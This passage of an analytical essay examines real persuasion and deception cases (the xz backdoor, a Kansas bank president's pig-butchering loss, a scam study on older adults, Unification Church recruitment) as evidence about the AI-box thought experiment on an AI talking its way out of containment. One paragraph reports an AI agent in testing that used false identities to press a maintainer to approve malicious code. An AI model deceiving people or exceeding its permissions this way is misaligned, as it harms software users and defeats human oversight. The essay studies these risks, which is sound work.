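The public complaints were also few. Securelist lists six short messages from Kumar and two from Ens, the first of which was a polite question. The campaign against Collin on the list lasted about two months of the two years and four months between Jia Tan's first patch and the backdoor. But the list was so small that two people could seem like many. Przymus and Durieux count only 29 people who had been active on it before Jia Tan's first contribution went in.

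The lack of other help may have mattered more than the complaints. Mensching (2024) points out in *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* that nobody else in the exchange offered to do any of the work. Collin had explained that a co-maintainer would need skill, time and a long-term interest in this software. Jia Tan seemed to have all three and was the only candidate.

It is uncertain whether the complaining accounts belonged to the attacker. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen data, and Securelist finds similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts. Someone using Ens's name was still asking Collin about the speed of the Java version in March 2024, as either a real user or a careful impostor might.

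Securelist also considers the possibility that Jia Tan was honest until early 2024, when other people took advantage of a position Jia Tan had legitimately earned. In that case, the complaints of 2022 could have been a coincidence. The malicious changes came from Jia Tan's account at unusual times of day, which might mean that somebody else was using it, or only that the work was rushed. But a plan that began in 2024 seems unlikely, because the backdoor relied on a change that the Hans Jansen account had proposed in June 2023, and the same account later urged Debian to adopt the backdoored release. Fortune (2024) said that the attack was probably state-sponsored, but that nobody knew who Jia Tan was.

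### A gatekeeper who did not know he was guarding anything

In several ways, Collin was more like the AI-box gatekeeper than a help-desk agent or a nurse is. He and Jia Tan communicated only by text, as far as anyone knows. The decision was his alone. He also had time to think and, unlike someone who clicks on a phishing link, he knew he was giving somebody else authority over the software.

But Collin did not know what Jia Tan wanted and had no reason to think there was anything to contain, whereas the AI-box gatekeeper knows from the start that the other party is trying to get out. Collin gave Jia Tan permission to maintain xz, and Jia Tan used it for something Collin had never agreed to. Under the rules of the role-play, his decision would not count as a release, just as giving the AI a limited internet connection would not.

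There is also no sign that Collin broke an explicit commitment, since he had not promised to keep sole control of xz and no rule required it. If someone had asked him in 2021 whether he would ever share the work with a capable volunteer, he would probably have said that he hoped to. He never said that he would refuse, so his case provides no evidence for the self-prediction claim.

What he agreed to was also reasonable given what he knew. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an early analysis, reports no known malicious content in Jia Tan's first contributions. It mentions one suspicious change from November 2021, but does not establish whether that change was related to the backdoor. Even a perfect review of Jia Tan's 2022 work on xz would probably have found nothing wrong, because the malicious changes came two years later.

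A long record of good work shows that a volunteer is competent, but it is poor evidence of good intentions, because an attacker who wants the maintainer's trust will do good work too. Persistence may even be a slight warning sign, because most volunteers lose interest and a paid attacker may not. Suppose that 100,000 people send a first patch to some open-source project and that ten of them are attackers. If half of the attackers but only 5 per cent of the honest volunteers are still helping a year later, five attackers and about 5,000 honest volunteers remain. The chance that a given helper is an attacker has risen tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, but a maintainer who trusts such a helper will still be right about 999 times in 1,000.

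*Beneath the Mask* (2025) proposes using public records of people's contributions to detect unusual behaviour like Jia Tan's. Such a tool would have to tell attackers from keen volunteers, and Przymus and Durieux doubt that anyone can do this reliably, even though some of Jia Tan's behaviour looks odd in hindsight. Checking identities might help more. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that government participants at a meeting on software security thought it important to know who had developed the software they used. Collin could have asked for a video call, which might have deterred someone using a false name but would not have revealed a motive.

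The stakes also differed from those in the role-play. Sharing control offered Collin relief from unpaid work he was struggling to do, and he knew of nothing he stood to lose.

The case supports the reliability claim, because the safety of many computers depended on one tired volunteer's judgement of a stranger. It does not show how often such judgements go wrong. Cox says it appears to be the first known serious attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. That could mean few people attempt such attacks, most who do fail, or others have succeeded unnoticed.

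### Attempts that maintainers refused

In April 2024, two organisations that support open-source projects, the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation, jointly reported failed attempts to gain maintainer access. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, by Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, describes a series of similar emails, sent under different names, to the council that oversees OpenJS projects. The emails urged the council to fix critical weaknesses in a popular project, without saying what these were, and asked it to make the sender or senders maintainers. The council gave none of them access. OpenJS staff noticed a similar pattern in two projects outside the foundation, and warned the American government's cybersecurity agency.

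These requests were easier to refuse than Jia Tan's because the senders had done little work on the project and wrote to a council whose members could discuss the requests with each other. Nobody has publicly established who the senders were or that they meant harm, although the foundations considered the attempt credible. The alert covers only attempts that people recognised, and a successful takeover may still be undiscovered. Most published accounts of deception have the opposite bias, because they leave out the failures.

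Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam warn maintainers about strangers who ask for authority, other strangers who vouch for them, and false urgency. They also advise maintainers to notice when a conversation makes them feel inadequate or guilty about not doing enough, since an attacker may be exploiting their sense of duty. Ens's reply about Collin's health is an obvious example, but an impatient user with no hidden purpose might also have written it.

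The alert recommends having a second developer review every change where possible, even a maintainer's. That might have stopped the backdoor, but Collin was already a second reader for some of Jia Tan's work. He is recorded as having added a change in February 2024 that quietly disabled a security feature through a tiny error. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, though Jia Tan may have forged the record. A reviewer who trusts the author after two years of good work may not look very hard. Reviewing the public code also could not have caught the part that Jia Tan added only to the download package.

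Somebody had to do years of routine work to make Jia Tan credible. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce that work by producing believable contributions.

In July 2026 an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing used false identities to press a real maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes this as the most serious of 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters for the runs. The attempt took place within four days, so the agent had no long record of good work for the maintainer to weigh against the suspicious code.

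## Confidence schemes: a Kansas bank president and a staged call to older adults

Jia Tan won Collin's trust with two years of useful work. A swindler can win trust with less work by making victims believe they are getting rich. In a confidence scheme, swindlers gradually lead victims to trust them and hand over money willingly. In the summer of 2023, one such scheme destroyed a Kansas bank when its president, Shan Hanes, sent away the bank's money.

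### Six weeks at Heartland Tri-State Bank

Heartland Tri-State Bank lent mainly to farmers around Elkhart, a town of about 2,000 people. Hanes had spent some 30 years at the bank and its predecessor, had chaired the Kansas Bankers Association and had testified before Congress. He distrusted cryptocurrency and once told a colleague that people who used it must have "something they are trying to hide", according to *The Cryptocurrency Scam That Turned a Small Town Against Itself* (2025), a feature in The New York Times Magazine. Engen's *Victim or Perpetrator?* (2025) recounts that Hanes told the trade magazine Bank Director in 2022 that awareness of cryptocurrency was a top priority for his board.

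In December of that year a woman using the name Bella approached him on social media. She said her aunt ran a cryptocurrency firm in Australia, and she introduced him to a website that looked like an investment platform. Soon they were messaging several times a day. Hanes first made small purchases with his own money. NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency 'pig butchering' scam wrecks Kansas bank* reports, citing court filings, that he then spent $60,000 from a daughter's college fund and, in early 2023, stole $40,000 from his church and $10,000 from an investment club.

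Hanes then used the bank's money. *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that he ordered ten wire transfers between 30 May and 7 July 2023, ranging from $1.4 million to $10.3 million and totaling about $47.1 million. (The FDIC OIG's *Former CEO of failed bank sentenced to prison* counts eleven, apparently because it includes an earlier transfer of $5,000.) The money went to a cryptocurrency account in Hanes's name, and he passed it on to accounts that the swindlers seem to have controlled. Heartland had only $13.7 million of capital, so it borrowed about $45 million from two other institutions in those weeks.

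The bank's chief financial officer alerted regulators on 21 July, and the state closed Heartland a week later. Another Kansas bank took over the deposits, so customers lost nothing, but the failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $54 million. Shareholders lost about $9 million, but the FBI later recovered about $8 million, which a judge awarded to them.

Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement by a bank officer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas sentenced him to 293 months in prison, or more than 24 years (*Judgment in a Criminal Case*, 2024). That was the top of the sentencing guidelines range and 29 months more than prosecutors had requested.

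### Who sent the money and who refused

Hanes could not send the money alone. Bank rules required a second employee to complete each wire, and staff followed that rule every time, but they broke the rules on transfer limits and on reporting insider abuse. A sender could transfer at most $5 million a day until 24 June, when the board cut the limit to $3 million in the middle of the fraud. Six of the ten transfers exceeded the limit in force at the time. The last three, of $3.3 million, $8 million and $4.4 million, were all above the new limit. Employees also had to report any suspected abuse by an insider, whatever the amount, but they filed the first report on 24 July, more than two weeks after the last transfer.

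The inspector general believes that the bank would not have sent the money if employees had followed its policies. The daily limits alone don't support that view, because four of the ten transfers were within them, and at $3 million a day Hanes could have sent the whole sum in 16 days. The duty to report suspicious activity supports it better, since it covered all ten transfers. In April 2022, a month for which examiners had records, Heartland had sent only one wire of more than $1 million. Hanes's wires were far larger and named a cryptocurrency platform, a strange payee for a farm bank.

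Engen reports that the chief financial officer signed off on eight of the ten. This officer was also responsible for reporting suspicious transactions and sat on the board, so three of the bank's safeguards depended heavily on one of Hanes's subordinates. Reserve Bank staff thought that employees may have hesitated to question a boss who dominated the bank and was prominent in the town. Hanes had also falsely told his colleagues that he was helping a client.

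These employees were more like the AI-box gatekeeper than the help-desk agents were, because they had explicit rules and knew exactly who was asking. But they were wrong about why the president wanted the money, and he had power over their jobs, which the AI player does not have over the gatekeeper.

On the morning of 5 July, Hanes asked Brian Mitchell, a neighbour who owned a farm and a chain of cinemas, to lend him $12 million for ten days in return for $1 million. He showed Mitchell a balance of at least $40 million on his phone and said he needed the loan to release the money from a platform in Hong Kong. Mitchell refused, told Hanes more than once that he was being scammed, and told him to fly to Hong Kong and collect a cheque. Later that day, Hanes had the bank wire another $8 million.

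Mitchell heard the following week that money had left the bank, and alerted a director. Hanes then asked the board to borrow $18 million more, which he said would recover everything. Jim Tucker, a farmer on the board, worried that the explanation might sway some of the older directors, including his father. The board voted unanimously the next day to refuse.

Mitchell and the directors had heard about the frozen cryptocurrency, but the staff had heard about a client in need. That may be why Mitchell and the directors refused and the staff complied. But Mitchell and most of the directors did not work for Hanes, and the directors already knew that tens of millions were missing when he asked for more. One case cannot separate the effects of these differences, and the same problem arises in comparing Hofling's nurses with Rank and Jacobson's.

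### The stages of the scheme

*The Big Con* (1940), by the American linguist David Maurer, describes how professional swindlers worked in the early twentieth century, based largely on what they told him. A confidence scheme needed a victim, called the mark, and usually a fake business, such as a betting club full of actors. The mark met a friendly stranger, heard about a supposedly sure way to win, and made a small profit, which the swindlers called "the convincer". They then found out how much money the mark could raise and sent him home to fetch it.

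In one version, the swindlers let the mark win a very large bet on credit, but the club's manager would not pay until the mark showed that he could have covered a loss. The mark brought his own cash to prove it and lost it through a staged mistake. Hanes made a very similar request to Mitchell when he said he needed the $12 million to help "verify" money that was already his.

Investigators call the modern version "pig butchering" because the swindler fattens the victim before taking everything. The table lists the stages and what is known about each in Hanes's case.

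| Stage | How it works | In Hanes's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A stranger becomes a friend or partner | "Bella" exchanged messages with him, usually several times a day |
| Small gain | A modest stake appears to grow | The app showed promising returns on his first purchases |
| Larger stake | The victim puts in savings, then borrowed or stolen money | He went from his daughter's college fund to wires of more than $10 million |
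| Blocked withdrawal | The victim learns that the profit exists but is stuck | He believed that about $40 million was frozen in Hong Kong |
| Further payment | Another sum will supposedly release it | He wired $12.4 million on 5 and 7 July and asked the board for $18 million |

Most people would find the small gain reassuring, although it is worthless as evidence that the platform is honest. A fraudulent platform can show a profit to everyone, while an honest investment sometimes loses money. Suppose a cautious investor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a platform is a fraud, that every fraud shows an early gain, and that half of honest investments do. Among 100 such platforms, 20 frauds and 40 honest ones will show a gain, so seeing a gain should raise the investor's estimate of the chance of fraud from 20 per cent to 33.

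Once a withdrawal is blocked, refusing to pay the release fee seems to the victim like throwing away money they already own, whereas declining to invest would only have meant giving up a possible profit. The swindler can also demand more fees. Prosecutors wrote that each payment in such a scheme leads to a new need for funds "to guarantee or unfreeze the earlier transfers".

Maurer's swindlers also had to get the victim to go away afterwards. *On Cooling the Mark Out*, a 1952 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman, begins with the gang member who stays behind to console the mark, so that the mark accepts the loss and does not go to the police. The essay is mainly about how ordinary institutions do something similar for people who have lost a job or a reputation. Hanes's contacts instead kept him hoping to recover the money. He told the court that he flew to Perth to get it back in January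 2024, six months after the bank closed, and that they stayed in touch until he landed. A victim who still expects to be paid has little reason to complain, and Hanes could hardly have gone to the police without confessing.

### A broken commitment or a hope of recovery

As a bank officer, Hanes was under an explicit commitment, and breaking it was a crime. "Bella" may have deceived him about who she was and whether the profits existed, but he must have known whose money he was sending. He gave colleagues false explanations, which suggests he knew they would not accept the true one. Of the people in the record so far, he comes closest to a gatekeeper who knowingly breaks a rule.

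But there is no sign that anyone argued him out of the rule. Little of what "Bella" wrote to him is public, and she may only have asked for money and left him to find it. He proposed to return Mitchell's $12 million in ten days, so he may have thought of the transfers as loans that he would repay before anybody noticed. If so, he still accepted that stealing from the bank was wrong, but told himself that he was borrowing.

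His motive seems to have shifted as the sums grew. Stang's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), which Hanes's lawyer filed to ask for a shorter term, puts Hanes's own losses at about $1.16 million. But $964,081 of that was stock in the bank's holding company, which became worthless when the bank failed. Without the stock, he had lost about $195,000, or $245,000 with the money from the church and the club. The first large wire was for $1.5 million, about six times what he had to win back, so by then he was probably pursuing the profits shown on the screen.

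By 5 July Hanes had sent about $34.7 million of the bank's money, more than four-fifths of the balance he showed Mitchell. He now owed the bank most of the money he hoped to release. Suppose he saw a payment of $8 million as a bet on getting $40 million out. For the bank, the bet would be worth taking only if the chance of success were above 20 per cent. But Hanes already faced ruin and prison, and losing another $8 million would make his own position little worse, so even a 2 per cent chance might have seemed worth taking. When people keep a commitment because they fear the consequences of breaking it, they have little reason to keep it once they already face those consequences.

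Officials and neighbours have judged Hanes's guilt differently. *Fmr. executive pleads guilty after losing bank's $47.1 million in crypto scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, quotes the chief prosecutor calling him "a liar and a master manipulator". His lawyer called him "the pig that was butchered". In McCoy's *A bank failure shattered trust in this Kansas town*, Mitchell speaks of a "turning point when the victim became the thief". These descriptions are compatible. Hanes said he believed in the deal until the end. That might have been a plea for leniency, but a man who knew the money was gone would have had no reason to fly to Australia for it.

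The case is some evidence for the self-prediction claim. Hanes had warned others about cryptocurrency and considered himself alert to its dangers, and neither this nor a friend's blunt warning stopped him. However, there is no record of him saying he could never fall for such a scheme. Selection on success applies here too, since a banker who deleted the same first message would not have made the news.

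The case is relevant to the takeover claim because people of ordinary ability deceived Hanes mostly through written messages and a fake website. But they had months to do it, and Hanes took their false story for fact. He also made dozens of decisions, while the AI-box gatekeeper makes only one, whether to type the release. No single payment before the end of May was large enough to endanger the bank.

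### A staged call to older adults in Chicago

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) give a better idea of how often such approaches succeed in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, because they counted everyone they targeted. They invented an agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force and used its name to contact 644 people in the Chicago area who belonged to a long-running study of ageing. The participants' average age was almost 86, more than three-quarters were women, and they had an average of 16 years of education.

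In the autumn of 2021 the researchers sent each person two letters about suspicious activity on a file connected with their Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent also tried to call everyone twice. The agent said somebody had requested a change to the person's account, asked whether the request was genuine, and then asked for personal details. The researchers sorted people by what they did on the phone.

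| Response | People | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not answer or call in | 441 | 68.5% | – |
| Talked, but with doubts | 97 | 15.1% | 47.8% |
| Talked without doubts, or gave information | 106 | 16.4% | 52.2% |

In this study, slightly more than half of the older adults who spoke to the agent raised no doubts or gave information away, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 59 per cent. Among those without a dementia diagnosis, the figure was 91 of 184, or 49 per cent, so dementia does not explain the rate. The usual summary, that 16 per cent of older adults were vulnerable, is correct for the whole sample, but two-thirds of the sample never spoke to the agent. Some of them may screen their calls as a precaution, and others were perhaps out.

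The most vulnerable group, however, includes people who only confirmed that they had not changed their account, which a careful person might also say about a change they knew nothing of. About 12 per cent of the 644 gave personal information. Close to 5 per cent, or roughly 15 per cent of those who talked, gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The share who gave those digits is the clearest measure of harmful disclosure, and among those who talked it is much lower than the headline figure.

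Yu and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because real criminals name real agencies. This is plausible, but the participants had also agreed to yearly examinations by researchers and may have been more accustomed to answering official-sounding questions than other people are. Nobody asked them for money, so the test covers only the first stage of a confidence scheme and doesn't show how many of the 106 would have sent their savings.

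People who yielded scored lower on a questionnaire about scam awareness, and the difference remained when the researchers excluded those with dementia. Self-reports therefore have some value for predicting behavior, but they were a weak guide here because the groups differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

The participants had no rule against talking to the agency and no specific warning, so the test does not measure how well people keep to a decision to refuse. Most participants in Chicago were safe because they never picked up the telephone. The AI-box role-play removes that protection by requiring the gatekeeper to stay in the conversation for at least two hours.

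### How common fraud is

Published rates of fraud differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate, combining earlier surveys, that 1 in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment falls victim to financial fraud each year. Those surveys all relied on people to recognise the fraud, remember it and admit it to an interviewer.

Definitions matter at least as much. In American government surveys covering 2017, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, estimated that 15.9 per cent of adults had been victims of fraud, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated 1.25 per cent. The Commission's count included weight-loss products that did not work and bills for goods that people had never agreed to buy. The Bureau counted only a few kinds of fraud, and only when the victim had paid.

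Some surveys also include crimes that involve no persuasion. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated about 4 million incidents of fraud in the year to March 2025. More than half were misuse of a bank or card account, which a thief can commit with stolen card details without ever talking to the owner.

Official complaint counts miss fraud that people don't report. Older Americans sent the Federal Trade Commission nearly half a million fraud reports in 2022, with losses of more than $1.5 billion. AARP, an organisation for older people, estimates that they lose more than $8 billion a year to fraud by strangers. For the type of fraud that the Chicago test imitated, the FBI recorded just over 3,000 victims aged 60 or more in 2021, fewer than 1 in 20,000 of the more than 70 million Americans of that age.

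Dollar totals are even less useful for judging how easily people yield. The FBI's figure for losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose from $907 million in 2021 to $2.57 billion in 2022. The increase could mean more victims, larger losses per victim or more complaints. Hanes alone lost the equivalent of nearly 2 per cent of the 2022 total.

None of these figures shows how many attempts failed. If the rate of 1 in 18 a year is right, and each person receives ten fraudulent approaches a year, about 0.6 per cent of approaches succeed. If each person receives a hundred, about 0.06 per cent succeed. This assumes that all approaches and people are alike, which they are not, but it shows that there can be a good deal of fraud even if people refuse nearly every time.

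The yearly rate also doesn't show how many people will ever be victims. Over ten years, 44 per cent would fall victim at least once if everyone had the same risk each year, but under 6 per cent would if the same people fell victim every year. The actual share must lie between these figures and depends, as with phishing, on how much people differ in susceptibility.

### Why some fraudsters are hard to believe

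Emails offering a share of a Nigerian fortune have been a joke for decades, yet fraudsters went on mentioning Nigeria in the first line. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that this may be profitable. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes time. Most people who reply to a believable email will become suspicious later and never pay, so the fraudster wastes time on them. An absurd story discourages those people from replying.

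The model is simple. Let N be the number of people who receive the email, and d the share who would eventually pay. Of these, a share t reply, and each brings the fraudster a gain G. Among everyone else, a share f reply, and each of them costs C in wasted effort. The expected profit is:

N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

Suppose a million people receive the email and 100 of them would eventually pay $2,000 each. Each reply from anyone else wastes $20 worth of work. A believable story draws replies from 80 of the 100 and 1 per cent of the others. A far-fetched one draws replies from only 50 of the 100, but from just 0.02 per cent of the others.

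| | Believable story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from people who will not | 9,999 | 200 |
| Gain from those who pay | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the wasted replies | $199,980 | $4,000 |
| Profit | −$39,980 | $96,000 |
| Share of those replying who pay | 0.8% | 20% |

With the worse story, the fraudster loses 30 victims but makes a profit instead of a loss, because people who will pay are rare. When only one person in 10,000 would pay, replies from even a small share of the others are enough to overwhelm the fraudster.

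Herley's argument is theoretical, and he did not test it on fraudsters. Some fraudsters may simply copy emails that worked for others, or write badly. The model also suits mass emails better than the scheme that caught Hanes, which had a convincing website and took someone months of work. That effort makes sense only when the victim has a lot to lose.

The result also depends on what a conversation costs. If software handled the replies for $2 each instead of $20, the believable story would earn about $140,000 and the far-fetched one about $99,600. Fraudsters would then make more money with the believable story, even though more sceptics would reply and the fraud would succeed with a smaller share of the people who replied.

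In the example, the fraudster with the far-fetched story writes to a million people and gets money from 50 of them, or one in 20,000. Those 50 are one in five of the people who reply, so someone who saw only those conversations might conclude that he was very persuasive. But the people who replied to his story were already likely to pay, and his skill in conversation may have added little.

The Chicago test offers weak evidence of the same effect. Of the 17 people who telephoned the fictitious agency after getting its letters or emails, 12 (71 per cent) fell into the most vulnerable group, compared with 51 per cent of the 186 who only answered the agent's call. With only 17 callers, chance could explain the gap, but it is in the direction Herley's model would predict.

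Nobody knows how many people ignored the swindlers before Hanes replied. *The Cryptocurrency Scam That Turned a Small Town Against Itself* reports that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, concluded that the same group had apparently taken more than $9 million from a man in Minnesota. The group could have approached a hundred people or a hundred thousand to find these two victims. An AI with a single appointed gatekeeper could not search a crowd for someone it could persuade, and its gatekeeper might be someone like Mitchell.

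## Recruitment at Unification Church workshops

In 1979 the British sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops that the Unification Church held in the London area, and recorded who joined and how long they stayed. Religious recruiters rarely publish such figures, and the swindlers who deceived Hanes left no count of the people who ignored them.

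The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded the church in Seoul in 1954, and his followers regarded him as the Messiah. In the 1970s it was one of the West's most notorious high-control groups, which closely regulate their members' contacts, time and beliefs. Most people would call such groups cults. Full-time members gave up careers to sell flowers and look for recruits in the street, and many married a near-stranger Moon chose for them. A guest who joined therefore gave up far more than an employee who hands over an office key.

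### A thousand guests in London

In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), Barker recounts that a church member suggested the study to her and that starting it on her own terms took about two years. She obtained independent funding, drew a random sample of interviewees from a complete list of members, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

*Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of Barker's book, describes how members at the workshops smothered guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important information about the church.

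The conversion rate is the share of people at a given stage of recruitment who go on to join. About 90 per cent of Barker's guests did not join at all, about 8 per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were members two years later. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) reports similar results for 104 guests in the United States, whom the psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested at intervals during a 21-day series of workshops. The table shows both studies, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

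| Stage | London, 1979 (Barker) | United States (Galanter) |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a first workshop | More than 1,000 | 104 |
| Continued after the first two days | – | 30 (29%) |
| Joined for more than a week | About 80 (8%) | 9 (9%) |
| Still a member after one year | About 50 (5%) | 6 (6%) |
| Still a member after two years | Fewer than 40 (under 4%) | – |

Other accounts of Barker's study give different numbers, most of them compatible with these. Sexton reports, apparently rounding, that 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members after two years. *Brief Amicus Curiae*, which scholars filed with the US Supreme Court in support of the church, cites page 146 of Barker's book for "fewer than ten percent" and "fewer than four percent".

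In a copy of Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, a reviewer writes that fewer than 25 per cent of guests joined for more than a week. This is true, because 8 per cent joined, but it suggests a rate about three times the actual one. The reviewer's figure of 5 per cent after one year is consistent with the 8 per cent who joined and the 4 per cent who remained after two years.

Some writers say that 90 per cent of the guests had "no further involvement". In her own summary, Barker says only that they did not become members. This is a weaker claim, because a guest can attend a second course and still decline to join. In Galanter's study, 21 of the 30 people who continued after the first weekend did not join.

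The reviewer also writes that fewer than one in 200 of everyone who ever visited a church centre were members two years later. This rate is lower because it starts from an earlier stage. If 4 per cent of workshop guests and 0.5 per cent of visitors stayed for two years, about one visitor in eight went on to a workshop. Many others presumably refused a leaflet in the street and never visited, so the rate per person approached must have been lower still. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists 1,621 people who applied for London workshops in 1978 and 1979. Some may have dropped out before the first lecture, although the two counts may not cover the same months.

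If 80 of Barker's 1,000 guests joined, the underlying rate was probably between 6 and 10 per cent. Galanter's smaller sample, in which 9 of 104 joined, is compatible with a rate from 4 to 16 per cent, so the close agreement between the two studies is partly luck.

The high turnover helps explain why so many people overestimated the church's success. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners rang in. One of them, the chairman of an anti-cult group, said he knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker replied that even if hundreds had joined, most could have left. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimates that 30,000 people or more may have passed through the church in the West during the 1970s, although it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there at once. She adds in *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) that people were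 more likely to count those who joined than those who left. Neither the church, which wanted to look successful, nor its opponents, who wanted it to look dangerous, had much reason to correct the total.

### Friends inside and outside

Barker compared members with people of similar background who had no connection with the church. She found no strong sign that members were unusually suggestible. Sexton reports that British members resembled the British comparison group more than they resembled members from other countries. One of the clearest differences was that members, when describing their ideals at the time they met the church, were especially likely to say they had wanted "something" but did not know what.

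Galanter's results suggest that belief mattered early on and personal ties later. The 30 people who stayed beyond the first weekend had warmer feelings towards the group and accepted more of its creed than the 74 who left. Of these 30, the nine who finally joined were no more convinced, and felt no closer to the group, than the 21 who left later. But the nine had weaker ties to people outside the group.

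Nine people are too few to conclude much from this. In a comparison of nine people with 21, only a very large difference in belief, of more than one standard deviation, was likely to show up. The finding about outside ties is more secure because it appeared despite the small numbers, although a study that tests many possible differences will sometimes find one by chance.

Other research has also linked conversion to personal ties. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed the church's first small group of American converts, and concluded that people joined when their attachments to members outweighed their attachments to everyone else. In 1980 Stark and William Bainbridge published figures from Mormon missionaries in Washington state. About one in a thousand calls at strangers' doors eventually led to a conversion, compared with about half of first meetings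 at the home of the person's Mormon friend or relative.

Friendship cannot account for the whole of that gap, because Mormons choose which friends to invite. Suppose a couple has 50 friends outside the church and invites only the two who have been asking about it. If one converts, the missionaries record a success rate of 50 per cent, although only 2 per cent of the couple's friends have converted. The figures still show that a recruiter has a great advantage when friends introduce him, because he can find out who is interested before he asks for anything.

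The Unification Church mostly recruited strangers, so it had to create friendships at the workshop. That may be why its members gave guests so much attention, and why guests in Galanter's study who had strong ties at home were harder to keep. It also suggests that a guest's resistance depended on more than how well they could answer the lectures, since a person may find an argument convincing and still go home because somebody is expecting them.

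### The Californian workshops

In London, guests who came to a workshop usually knew that the Unification Church ran it. The church's branch near San Francisco was much less open. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit called Chris who agreed to stay for a second week at a farm in Boonville and then signed up for three more, without learning that the church ran it. Galanter later wrote that recruitment in the area was generally surreptitious. Church members from different parts of the country had told him that about half of new recruits in the early 1970s came in through deception.

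Leaving could also be difficult. One guest at a seven-day workshop in Barrytown, New York, wrote that members promised to call him a taxi and never did. When he called one himself, his backpack went missing, and he could leave only after threatening to sue. Although nobody had locked him in, a less persistent guest might have stayed another week.

It is uncertain how much better these methods worked, because there is no Californian count like the one Barker made in London. Lofland, who had watched the church's clumsy early efforts, wrote in 1978 that from about 1972 it had built what might prove to be one of the most effective conversion organisations ever devised. The San Francisco area supplied more recruits than anywhere else in the country, but it may have approached more people rather than persuaded a larger share of them. Galanter's American rate, based on 104 people, was only slightly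 higher than Barker's.

The deception also had limits. According to Sexton, 18 per cent of American members told Barker that they had not realised they were joining Moon's church until they had joined. That is a serious proportion, but about four in five did know beforehand. David Molko and Tracy Leal, former members who sued the church in California, alleged that recruiters had at first hidden who they were. In their brief, the scholars replied that both had learned the truth before they decided to join. If so, the false story brought them to the farm, but something else kept them there after they learned the truth. By contrast, the employees at Twente gave up their keys while they still believed the visitor, so they never had a chance to reconsider.

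The Californian recruits resemble the AI-box gatekeeper more than most fraud victims do, because by the time they joined, most knew who was recruiting them and what the group wanted. Unlike the gatekeeper, they had not decided beforehand to refuse. They had accepted an invitation to dinner or a weekend in the country, and could agree to each further step without breaking a promise.

### The argument over brainwashing

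Many people in the 1970s believed that groups like Moon's "brainwashed" their recruits. The word comes from attempts by Chinese and North Korean captors to convert American prisoners during the Korean War. Public fear of cults grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana. Many drank cyanide, and some were murdered. Barker (1986) describes a survey in Washington, DC, two months later, in which researchers asked residents what they thought of various religious movements, including one that did not exist. One person in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disapproved.

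Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group, because campaigners had told them that the recruiters' methods were almost irresistible and irreversible. Barker's figures are strong evidence against both beliefs. Nine in ten guests did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. She concludes that the explanation for joining lies "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole" than irresistible brainwashing.

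People can misjudge persuasion in either direction. The students who expected to refuse to unlock their phones underestimated how often people yield to a small, polite request, while parents and campaigners greatly overestimated how often people yield to a large one. That overestimate is what one might expect if people are less gullible than their reputation suggests.

The scholars' brief goes further than Barker's conclusion, and its reasoning does not hold. It argues that an environment that really removed people's free will would affect most of those exposed to it, so the workshops cannot have been coercive, since most people did not respond. A low overall rate rules out a method that works on nearly everybody, but it does not show how the method affects the few people on whom it works. If a drug made only 8 patients in 100 fall asleep, the low rate would not show that those eight had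 chosen to sleep.

The brief acknowledges that some other variable, "alone or interacting with" the church's practices, must explain why particular people joined. Critics of the church say almost the same when they argue that a workshop recruits only people whose circumstances make them vulnerable. The two sides disagree mainly about whether those people were persuaded or subjected to something worse, and a conversion rate cannot settle that.

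The American psychologist Michael Langone, a prominent critic of such groups, thinks the recruitment rate is impressively high. Nearly 4 per cent of people who came to a short workshop were full-time members two years later. He points out that only about 1 per cent of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings came forward to declare their faith, and those people then went back to their jobs and families.

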